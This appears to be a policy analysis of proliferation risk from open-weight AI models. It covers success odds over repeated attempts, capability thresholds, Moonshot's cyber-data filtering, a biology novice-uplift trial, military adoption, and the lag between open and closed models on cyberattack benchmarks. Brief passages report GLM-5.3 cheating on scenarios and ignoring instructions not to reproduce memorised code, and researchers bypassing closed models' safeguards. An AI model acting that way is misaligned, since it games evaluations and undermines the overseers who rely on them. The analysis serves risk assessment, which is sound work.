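A model that usually fails can still be dangerous if its user can keep trying. The reasoning is the same as for many holders who might each attempt a catastrophic attack. If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 30% of its attempts. A model with that success rate would finish at least once in ten attempts about 97% of the time.

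| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99.997% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The two ways of measuring spread partly overlap, because running more instances of a model can bring a holder over a capability threshold. Someone who can run 100 instances of a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a better chance of succeeding at least once than someone who can run one instance of a model that succeeds half the time. Storing extra copies without running them can't bring a holder over the threshold.

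The price of an attempt then matters as much as the quality of the model. AISI estimates that a full-length run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could buy 71 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. If each V4-Pro run had an independent 3% chance of success, there would be an 88% chance that at least one of the 71 succeeded. But V4-Pro did not get very far along "The Last Ones", and if its chance of success is zero, more runs would not help.

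The 97% figure is uncertain because it rests on a small sample. With three successes in ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, ten more attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

Attempts by the same model on the same target are also not independent. A 30% average success rate could mean that the model has a 30% chance on every network, or that it always succeeds on three networks out of ten and never on the other seven. With five attempts at each network, the model would break into 83% of them in the first case but still only 30% in the second, because it would get stuck at the same point every time. Changing the tools or the instructions can help more than repeating the same attempt.

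Defenders provide another reason why attempts are not independent. Suppose that after every failed attempt there is an even chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out for good. If *d* is that chance, the probability that the attacker ever succeeds is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

With *p* at 0.3 and *d* at 0.5, this is about 46%, no matter how many attempts the attacker can make. A range without defenders can therefore predict a model's first attempt reasonably well but its tenth very poorly. The limit applies to a single target, though, so an attacker who doesn't care which company gets hurt can move on to another.

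### Knowing which answer is right

Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognise a success. This is easy in most computer attacks, because the attacker can see whether they got in, but much harder with written advice on how to make something physical. Suppose a model gives ten different answers, only one of which would work. A user who can't tell them apart and has time to try only one has a 10% chance of success, the same as if the model had given a single answer. If each answer takes a month to check in a laboratory, finding the right one will take five and a half months on average.

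Checking results can be a large part of the work, as a legitimate experiment reported by CSIS shows. In 2026 researchers used AI to design thousands of possible genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They had to select fewer than 300 to make and test, and 16 worked. The model could easily have produced many more designs, but the team needed experts, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening to find the ones that worked. In such fields, more instances of a model add little unless the holder can also check more results. An expert who can reject most bad answers at sight will get far more from the same number of attempts than a beginner will.

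### The worst version of a model that anyone could make

Testing an open-weight model only as its developer released it is not enough, because people can retrain it. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025 with the open-weight model gpt-oss, examines how dangerous someone could deliberately make that model. The company's researchers used what they call "malicious fine-tuning", retraining gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it with web browsing for biology and on practice hacking challenges for cybersecurity.

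The researchers then compared the retrained gpt-oss with closed and open models. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below High in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, it might have slightly increased the biology capability available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This retraining test is much better for an open-weight model than checking whether it refuses harmful requests, because it comes closer to measuring the ability of the most determined holder, the one who matters for a catastrophic attack. The result still depends on how well OpenAI's team did the retraining, and a year or two of progress in methods could produce a more capable model from the same weights.

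A rule that only compares a new model with what is already available would also never stop a series of small improvements, which a fixed threshold eventually would. If every new open-weight model is only 5% more capable than the last, each developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference, but after 15 releases the best open model will be about twice as capable as at the start.

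In 2026, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses, while Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. In official tests, CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, which supports SaferAI's finding on ability.

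A slightly weaker model that always helps may be more useful to someone with bad intentions than a stronger one that refuses. But people can sometimes get around refusals. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to bypass the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the attempt to stay below a line

Moonshot tried to make K3.1 Pro safe enough to copy without limit. The launch post on Kimi, its product site, describes the model as K3 with much more computing spent on post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its main training. During this work, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. It traced the improvement to security-related training data and removed that data before finishing the version it meant to publish. According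 to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the effect of removing the data. In its internal test, a model receives a short hint and the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to take control of the program. A version of K3.1 Pro trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the release version and 33.3% for K3. Removing the data took away only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

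Even that small effect is uncertain. The three scores correspond exactly to 19, 17 and 7 tasks out of 21. The scores Moonshot gives for two rival open models also fit a total of 21, with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at 18 tasks (85.7%) and GLM-5.3 at 12 (57.1%). The test therefore probably has 21 tasks, or a multiple of 21. If it has 21, the filtered and unfiltered models differ by two tasks, and chance could easily account for that.

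Moonshot also published results on ExploitBench, a public test of the same kind of skill, and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduces them. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7%, against 91% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. In the joint British and American test in July, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%. The testers and methods may have differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable. But they suggest that within about three months, a model designed to have weaker hacking skills came close to the July level of the best closed models.

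Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports outside testing of K3.1 Pro since Moonshot published the weights on 5 November. Artificial Analysis, an independent evaluator, ran its cybersecurity tests on the model, which scored higher than any other open-weight model and refused no questions on safety grounds. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher. The two sources therefore disagree on whether K3.1 Pro extended what open-weight models could do, but neither suggests that its cyber ability is low.

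Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of dangerous abilities but doesn't stop it while general coding skill keeps improving. The evidence fits this, although it comes from one model and one company's choice of what to remove. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't show how much of the missing skill a user could restore by retraining K3.1 Pro on security material. The unfiltered version, which was only slightly better than the filtered one, gives a rough idea of what retraining could achieve.

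The larger problem is Moonshot's choice of threshold. It promised to stay behind the best closed models, not below the ability needed for a specified harm. That threshold rises whenever OpenAI or Anthropic releases a stronger model, whether or not computer users have had time to improve their defences. It also assumes that attackers can use the best closed models. For someone those companies would refuse or ban, the frontier is the best model that will help them, and K3.1 Pro may well have moved it. Moonshot replies that open access helps defenders inspect old software that nobody else is checking. This is a real benefit, but only if defenders fix the flaws before attackers use them.

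### Vague, self-interested and too simple

Capability thresholds are arguably too vague to bind anyone, because terms like "significantly" and "reasonably hardened" leave a company to decide how much help or protection is enough. One remedy is to agree on specific tests in advance, such as an AISI range, which a model either gets through or doesn't. But precise tests soon become outdated. The Zero Energy range was supposed to last a year, and a model got through it before then. A precise test can also be too narrow, since a model might fail it and still be able to do the harm another way. It seems best to keep the general wording as the standard and to publish, before testing a model, which results would count as crossing the threshold.

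Most thresholds also come from companies that want to sell or publish their models. OpenAI wrote the levels, ran the gpt-oss study and made the release decision, and Moonshot wrote the test it used to report its reduction. Moonshot had good reasons to look careful when it announced that reduction, because the White House was pressing it over its use of banned chips and China had just proposed controls on exporting AI tools for hacking.

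Companies' judgements of their own models do not always favour release. OpenAI rated its own model Critical and limited access to its full cyber abilities, although such a rating also advertises how powerful the model is. Outside tests are the best protection against bias in companies' judgements. Governments have interests too, and an American agency that tests Chinese models is not neutral, so it helps that Britain took part in the assessment of K3.

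The last objection is that a threshold reduces a gradual change to a yes or no. K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, so calling it either fully capable or incapable of the attack would be arbitrary. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by publishing the success rate along with the number of attempts, the budget and the help the model received, so that readers can judge what a user with more money or time might achieve.

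A developer still has to either publish a model's weights or keep them. For a closed model, it can set the cutoff close to the estimated threshold and tighten access if later tests show that the cutoff was wrong. It can't take back published weights, so the cutoff for an open-weight model should be low enough to allow for better tools, retraining and many more attempts than the testers could make.

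## Whether the holder can use the model

A test shows what a model can do for the people who tested it. Most holders have less skill and poorer equipment than AISI's specialists, and for a physical weapon they also need materials that a model cannot supply. A model can therefore pass every test for some harm while nearly everyone who has it remains unable to cause that harm.

### Money without know-how

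Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had almost everything a biological attack requires except the ability to do the work. In the early 1990s it had thousands of followers, its own laboratories, several members with science degrees and, by many estimates, hundreds of millions of dollars. It tried repeatedly to attack people with botulinum toxin and anthrax, but as far as anyone knows it harmed nobody with either. The anthrax it sprayed over a Tokyo neighbourhood in 1993 was a harmless strain from an animal vaccine. The cult was more successful with chemical weapons, using the nerve agent sarin to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway in 1995, though its leaders had hoped for far more deaths.

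Anyone who checked Aum against a list of complementary inputs in 1993 would probably have counted it as capable of a biological attack, but the list would not have covered how the cult worked. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for a study published in 2011 and found that Aum's strict hierarchy made it easy to start weapons programmes but distorted the work and the leaders' judgement of it. A good AI model might have caught some of the technical mistakes, but it would have helped less with the members' fear of contradicting their leader.

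### A trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on whether a model can supply what beginners lack comes from a randomised trial that the non-profit Active Site ran in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. They worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

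The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with strong records to predict the results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| | With AI models | Internet only |
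|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core sequence, forecasters' prediction | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core sequence, result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells, result | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Both groups did much worse than expected on the core sequence, and the difference between four successes and five is too small to be informative. The group with AI did better at growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

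Hong and colleagues then pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence of three tasks, the same statistical model gives a factor of 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Compounding the single-task figure over those three tasks would wrongly give a factor of nearly 2.9.

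### What the null result shows

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, since 73 of the 77 participants with access to them did not complete the core sequence. It is weak evidence on whether the models helped at all. So few participants succeeded that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completion.

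It's also unclear how the trial compares with a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, so they never had to buy anything or set anything up, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. These conditions would lead the trial to overestimate what a lone beginner could do. But participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, could not ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks, whereas a determined person might spend years. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

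Five people finished the core sequence with only the internet, so a few beginners could do this part of the work without AI if they were given a laboratory. A count of the holders that a model makes capable should leave them out.

### Bad advice or unskilled hands

The models had looked much more helpful on written questions and computer-based tasks. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that experts attempted.

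One explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits the explanation, because a video can show how to hold a tool.

But some participants failed because they used materials or methods that could not have worked, rather than because they lacked laboratory skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. In the DNA task, Hong and colleagues had recorded 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. Many of the 56, however, had also requested wrong materials and then used those. Only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked, so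 the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the problem to mistaken advice and find that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

The reanalysis makes the trial much less reassuring about current models, but it doesn't show that better advice would have doubled the number of successes, because the 29 who made the right choices may also have been the most careful workers.

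Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that an attacker's inexperience is a poor defence. They estimate that manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They think the simplest routes to biological harm need only the basic skills. The trial only partly supports this. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, but hardly anyone in either group completed the core sequence, so combining basic skills seems much harder than learning one. Jia and colleagues also point to the many students who learn laboratory work every year, but those students have teachers, and an attacker working in secret would not.

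A new trial would settle more than further argument about the old one. Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models. The closest laboratory study is *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot with inexperienced staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It usefully defines real uplift as AI raising a beginner's skills enough to perform a complex task competently, so getting a few steps further doesn't count.

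METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports newer evidence from a computing pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. If a newer model makes that much difference in biology too, results from mid-2025 are already a poor guide. GovAI recommends a new biology trial every six months and thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than cost.

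### People who are already experts

A model may help an expert more than a beginner, partly because the expert can ask better questions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which PhD-level biologists planned a catastrophic biological scenario on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, although even the best plan was not fully workable. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, thinks AI amplifies existing expertise and doesn't remove the need for it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*.

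If she is right, the first people AI brings over a biological threshold will be trained scientists who were already close to it. There are far fewer of them than beginners, and trials on beginners could keep finding no effect while the number of capable holders grew. No published trial has yet measured how much AI helps experts at the laboratory bench.

### Why armies don't use everything they can buy

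States have money and trained staff, but they can still fail to use a new technology. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, explains this with his adoption-capacity theory. To adopt a new way of fighting, a state or group needs enough money to buy or build the technology and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates.

Aircraft carriers are extremely expensive and require a navy to reorganise around them, so few countries have used them well. Suicide bombing costs very little, but it requires changes in tactics and recruiting that an established group may resist. The Provisional IRA did not adopt it, though many newer groups did.

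Organisational capacity is much harder to measure than money. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to gauge how rigid it was, but critics in H-Diplo/ISSF, an online forum for scholars, objected that size would be a better measure. The choice of measure matters because if researchers judge an organisation's capacity only by whether it succeeded, the theory that capacity explains success will always fit.

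For open-weight AI models, the theory implies that copies will spread much faster than effective use. Publishing the weights removes most of the cost of getting the model, but an army still has to organise its data, connect the model to its other systems and train officers to recognise bad answers. A small new group has less to reorganise, so it might adopt the model before a large army does, even if the group can do less with it.

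### The argument over drones

Drones are the closest test of whether a widely available military technology spreads as quickly as people fear. *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) disputes the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. It argues that advanced drones are hard to design and build, and that even the United States, Britain, Germany and France had struggled to produce or adopt them. A country that buys its drones still has to use them. *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (Gilli and Gilli, 2016) argues that the complexity and cost of the supporting systems, and the experience needed to operate and coordinate them, hold many countries back.

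Critics replied that drones had already spread widely. *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016) answered that having drones is different from having the organisation to use them in complex operations, and that simple countermeasures, even rifle fire, could defeat the drones of the time. Horowitz, Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann agreed that those drones would not change wars between states very much, but expected them to matter for counterterrorism and for authoritarian governments watching their own people.

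Evidence from later wars is mixed. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) examined fighting in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and concluded that drones were vulnerable to air defences and needed support from other forces. But since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used small, cheap drones in enormous numbers and with deadly effect. This doesn't refute Gilli and Gilli's findings, which concerned much more sophisticated aircraft, but it does show that an analyst can be right about the advanced version of a weapon and miss the harm that a crude version will do. Their argument about organisation has held up better, since Ukraine created a separate branch of its armed forces for drones in 2024.

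*Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 paper from the British defence institute RUSI, makes a similar distinction for weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. It sorts them into three categories that differ in sophistication and in what they demand of their users. A "minimum viable product" is just good enough to work, a "military off-the-shelf" weapon comes ready-made from an arms company, and a "boutique" system is an advanced one that a state develops for its own needs. A free AI model and commercial parts could help a poorly funded group build a minimum viable product, but the same model would be little help in building a boutique system, which takes an arms industry and years of testing.

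### Ordinary models in targeting and surveillance

China's armed forces have tried to use open-weight models. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no way to enforce it on weights that anyone could download. In October 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese military tenders mentioned DeepSeek's models and that a military vehicle from the state-owned company Norinco ran partly on DeepSeek's technology.

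These reports show that open models have reached people who work for an army, but not that the army fights better as a result. A research paper and a tender are signs of interest, and Reuters could not establish whether ChatBIT had entered service. Under adoption-capacity theory, these projects would be at an early stage, when the army has the technology but may not have changed how it operates.

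Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that policymakers have focused so much on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that they have neglected intelligence, surveillance and targeting, for which armies already use AI. A tool that matches names, photographs, locations and social contacts can help build a list of people to attack, even if it has no unusual scientific ability. They cite Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli systems that they say contributed to a large civilian death toll in Gaza through unreliable use of personal data.

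They directly criticize rules based on the computing used to train a model. The US government's reporting threshold at the time was 10²⁶ operations, and almost no existing model exceeded it. But the same criticism applies to capability thresholds that cover only a few extreme harms. A model can be far below every threshold for biology and cyberattacks and still help an army that has a surveillance network choose targets. The army already has nearly all the other inputs it needs, so an ordinary model may be enough to bring it over the threshold for targeting. A count of capable holders would include that army only if the analyst had chosen to count for targeting.

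There is less evidence that general-purpose models have made targeting much worse. Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that Lavender and Gospel are not such models, and several of their other examples are proposals or companies' advertisements. They want developers to remove personal data from training sets. This would protect people's privacy and might make it harder for a foreign army to learn about them from a commercial model, but the army could still supply the model with its own intercepted calls and photographs.

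### When an agent supplies the missing skill

The main objection to this is that an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, could supply the skills the holder lacks. The holder would then need only a goal and a computer. This is already nearly true for computer attacks. An agent that can get through AISI's hardened network in five hours doesn't need an expert user, although the holder would still have to avoid the police and turn stolen data into money.

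The objection is also strong for knowledge in general. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so a beginner might do better by letting the model do the work. But knowledge makes people capable only if they already have everything else they need, and many people with access to a suitable laboratory probably have the knowledge too. If the work needs only a laptop, a model that supplies the knowledge could create millions of capable holders.

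Agents plan well when they can check whether each step worked, as when breaking into a network, and less well when they have to judge for themselves what is worth trying. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a test in which agents read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments unaided, but kept pursuing ideas that weren't working. Expert reviewers rejected both resulting papers. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine leading models 15 open scientific problems, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions experts had set, according to Inc. Russia. GPT-6 Astra did much better than most of the others, so this weakness may not last. An agent that plans well would also reduce the number of human accomplices an attacker needs, and so the chance that one of them talks.

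Hands-on work still depends mostly on people, though less than it did. Scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University have built AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents turn a written request into a molecular biology experiment and operate the instruments. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that people built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, restocked it and dealt with some of the equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells, and did not test whether a beginner could do anything dangerous. Still, the person who requests an experiment no longer needs the skill to carry it out. If companies offer such laboratories as a service without checking what each experiment is for, customers could buy lab work as easily as access to a model.

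The objection is weakest for materials. An agent can look for a supplier, fill in the forms and place an order, but the supplier can refuse, and no amount of planning will give a country bomb material. As models supply more of the knowledge and do more of the planning, the number of people who could carry out a biological attack will depend more on who can get into a suitable laboratory and obtain what they need there. Analysts would learn more about that number by counting laboratories and their customers than by testing the model again.

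## How long a dangerous capability takes to become widely available

For a harm that needs little besides a computer, the attacker has no laboratory to find, so much depends on when a good enough model becomes free to download. The lag, the delay between a closed model and an open-weight one, dates that moment. It starts from a capability threshold, as a count of capable holders does, and it ends when anyone can begin making copies of a model that passes the threshold. For a threshold *θ*,

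lag(*θ*) = first date an open-weight model reaches *θ* − first date a closed model reaches *θ*

Defenders can treat the lag as a warning period. Until it ends, the developer of the closed model can refuse customers or withdraw the model, and everyone else can prepare. But the lag doesn't show how many people will be able to cause the harm afterward, because that also depends on their hardware, skill and other resources.

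### AISI's comparison of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI gave its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack ability. It chose two open-weight models that seemed to be the best available, DeepSeek's V4-Pro from April and GLM-5.2 from June. It then looked for earlier closed models that had done about as well on the same graded tasks and simulated networks, and compared the release dates.

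On the graded tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. It had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

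The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. On "The Last Ones", V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models for cyber. V4-Pro's lag on that network must therefore have been longer than seven months. Two models are also weak evidence that the lag is shrinking, although K3's results soon afterwards pointed the same way.

The open-weight models were cheaper to run than the Opus models. A full-length run on a simulated network cost $85 with either Opus model, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, the cost per task was $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and $12.50 for Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker who waited five months for V4-Pro could do some of the same work for about a 45th of the price. For high-volume misuse, the lower price may matter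 more than the delay. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers, so real costs may differ.

AISI's estimate covers only cyber capabilities, and it may slightly overstate the lag because there was no tuning for the open-weight models. It is also retrospective, and AISI warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

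### Kimi K3 and later tests

K3 was the first sign that they might. It finished "The Last Ones" once in the joint British and American assessment, and it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best US models were still far ahead. On average they gained the ability to run code of their choosing in 20 of the 41 tasks, which K3 never managed. CAISI cautions that its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on ExploitBench alone.

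K3 also passed a threshold on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular uses to test models. Every publicly evaluated model still scored zero at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026. K3 was the first open-weight model with a verified solution, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It had no verified success on Irregular's hardest tests, which require finding new flaws in real software. The company thinks K3 was held back more by unreliability over long tasks than by a lack of security knowledge.

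Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that by October GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 scenarios at least once each, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The model did not refuse any of the tasks. Its predecessor, GLM-5.2, had not completed any of the scenarios.

These results also show that the length of a lag depends on the starting date chosen. Help Net Security traces the first closed-model progress of this kind to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025. K3's weights came out about seven and a half months later. The lag is at least a month shorter if it is counted from the first recorded solutions in early 2026. Defenders learn of a new ability only when somebody demonstrates it, so the shorter figure is closer to the warning they had.

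A later test suggests that the best open-weight models had almost caught up on some attacks. AI model evaluator Vals ran the test on two simulated corporate networks. DeepSeek's model completed an average of 73% of the tasks, and OpenAI's Daybreak, a cyber model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with another OpenAI model. This report is second-hand and two simulated networks are a small sample, but if the scores are right, trusted-access programmes were protecting a fairly small advantage on these tasks.

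### A gap in months and a gap in score

The gap between open-weight and closed models can be measured in months or in ability, and the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI reports both using its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one number. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and eight points on the index.

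Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI took eight and a half months to go from one to the other. An open-weight model can still be eight points behind with a lag of only four months, because closed models improve in jumps. If a closed model jumped eight points four months ago, an open-weight model that has just passed the earlier level is four months and almost eight points behind.

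The gap in points can also change while the lag in months stays the same. On 20 April 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The lag in months for K2.6's level did not change, because closed models had passed that level in 2025.

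The gap on ExploitBench varied much more. In July K3 was 44 points behind the average of the best US models. In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed a perfect score, which put K3 68 points behind. In November K3.1 Pro cut the gap to about 25 points, although different testers produced these scores. Because no model can beat a perfect score, the gap can no longer grow, even if OpenAI's next model is much better at writing exploits.

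Which gap matters depends on the harm. If a model at a certain level can break into an ordinary clinic, the clinic's managers need to know when an open-weight model will reach that level. Learning that the best closed model is now 50 points better doesn't help them much unless someone is using that model to protect the clinic.

### Four months or eight to ten

An analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind closed models on tests with private questions, about twice Epoch's average of four months. On public tests, they were only 4 to 6 months behind. For a series of score levels on each test, the analysis measured the time between the first closed model to reach the level and the first open-weight one.

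The difference probably arises because developers can prepare for public tests, on purpose or by accident. The questions may be in the training data, or a team may keep adjusting its model until the score rises. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how large the effect could be. On a public set of advanced school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. Preparation doesn't explain all of that contrast, because the mathematics problems are also too easy to separate strong models.

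Irregular found more direct evidence of memorisation in GLM-5.3. It tested whether the model could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. In a separate test, the model kept reproducing memorised code after testers told it not to. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so these results don't show that only the open-weight scores are too high.

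Private tests may also exaggerate the lag. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid a Chinese developer's own service and use a copy of the model hosted by another company, which may run it badly. They also tend to test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a level early by luck.

The same model's lag can also differ considerably by type of task. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* gives V4-Pro's lag in general ability as eight months, three months longer than AISI's figure for the model's narrow cyber skills.

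| Open-weight model | What the testers compared | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| V4-Pro | Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| V4-Pro | Simulated networks (AISI) | None; below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
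| V4-Pro | Overall ability (Digital Watch) | Leading US models | About 8 months |

Both models were further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI found that the lag in cyber had narrowed since 2025, but the analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the general lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. Both findings could be right, since Chinese developers may have concentrated on programming, which also helps with hacking. For a skill that no public test covers, eight months or more is probably the better central guess, though somebody protecting a hospital should still plan for four months.

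### Why an average does not date a threshold

Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones" in April 2026. Adding AISI's lag estimate of 4 to 7 months to that date suggests that an open-weight model would finish it between August and November. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 finished the range in July and that Moonshot released the weights on 27 July under a custom licence. The lag was between three and four months.

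Whether K3 arrived early depends on what counts as reaching the threshold. If one success in ten attempts is enough, it did. If the model has to match Mythos Preview's three successes, K3 fell short, although a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time. If the model has to match the six or seven successes of the best closed models in July, K3 fell much further short.

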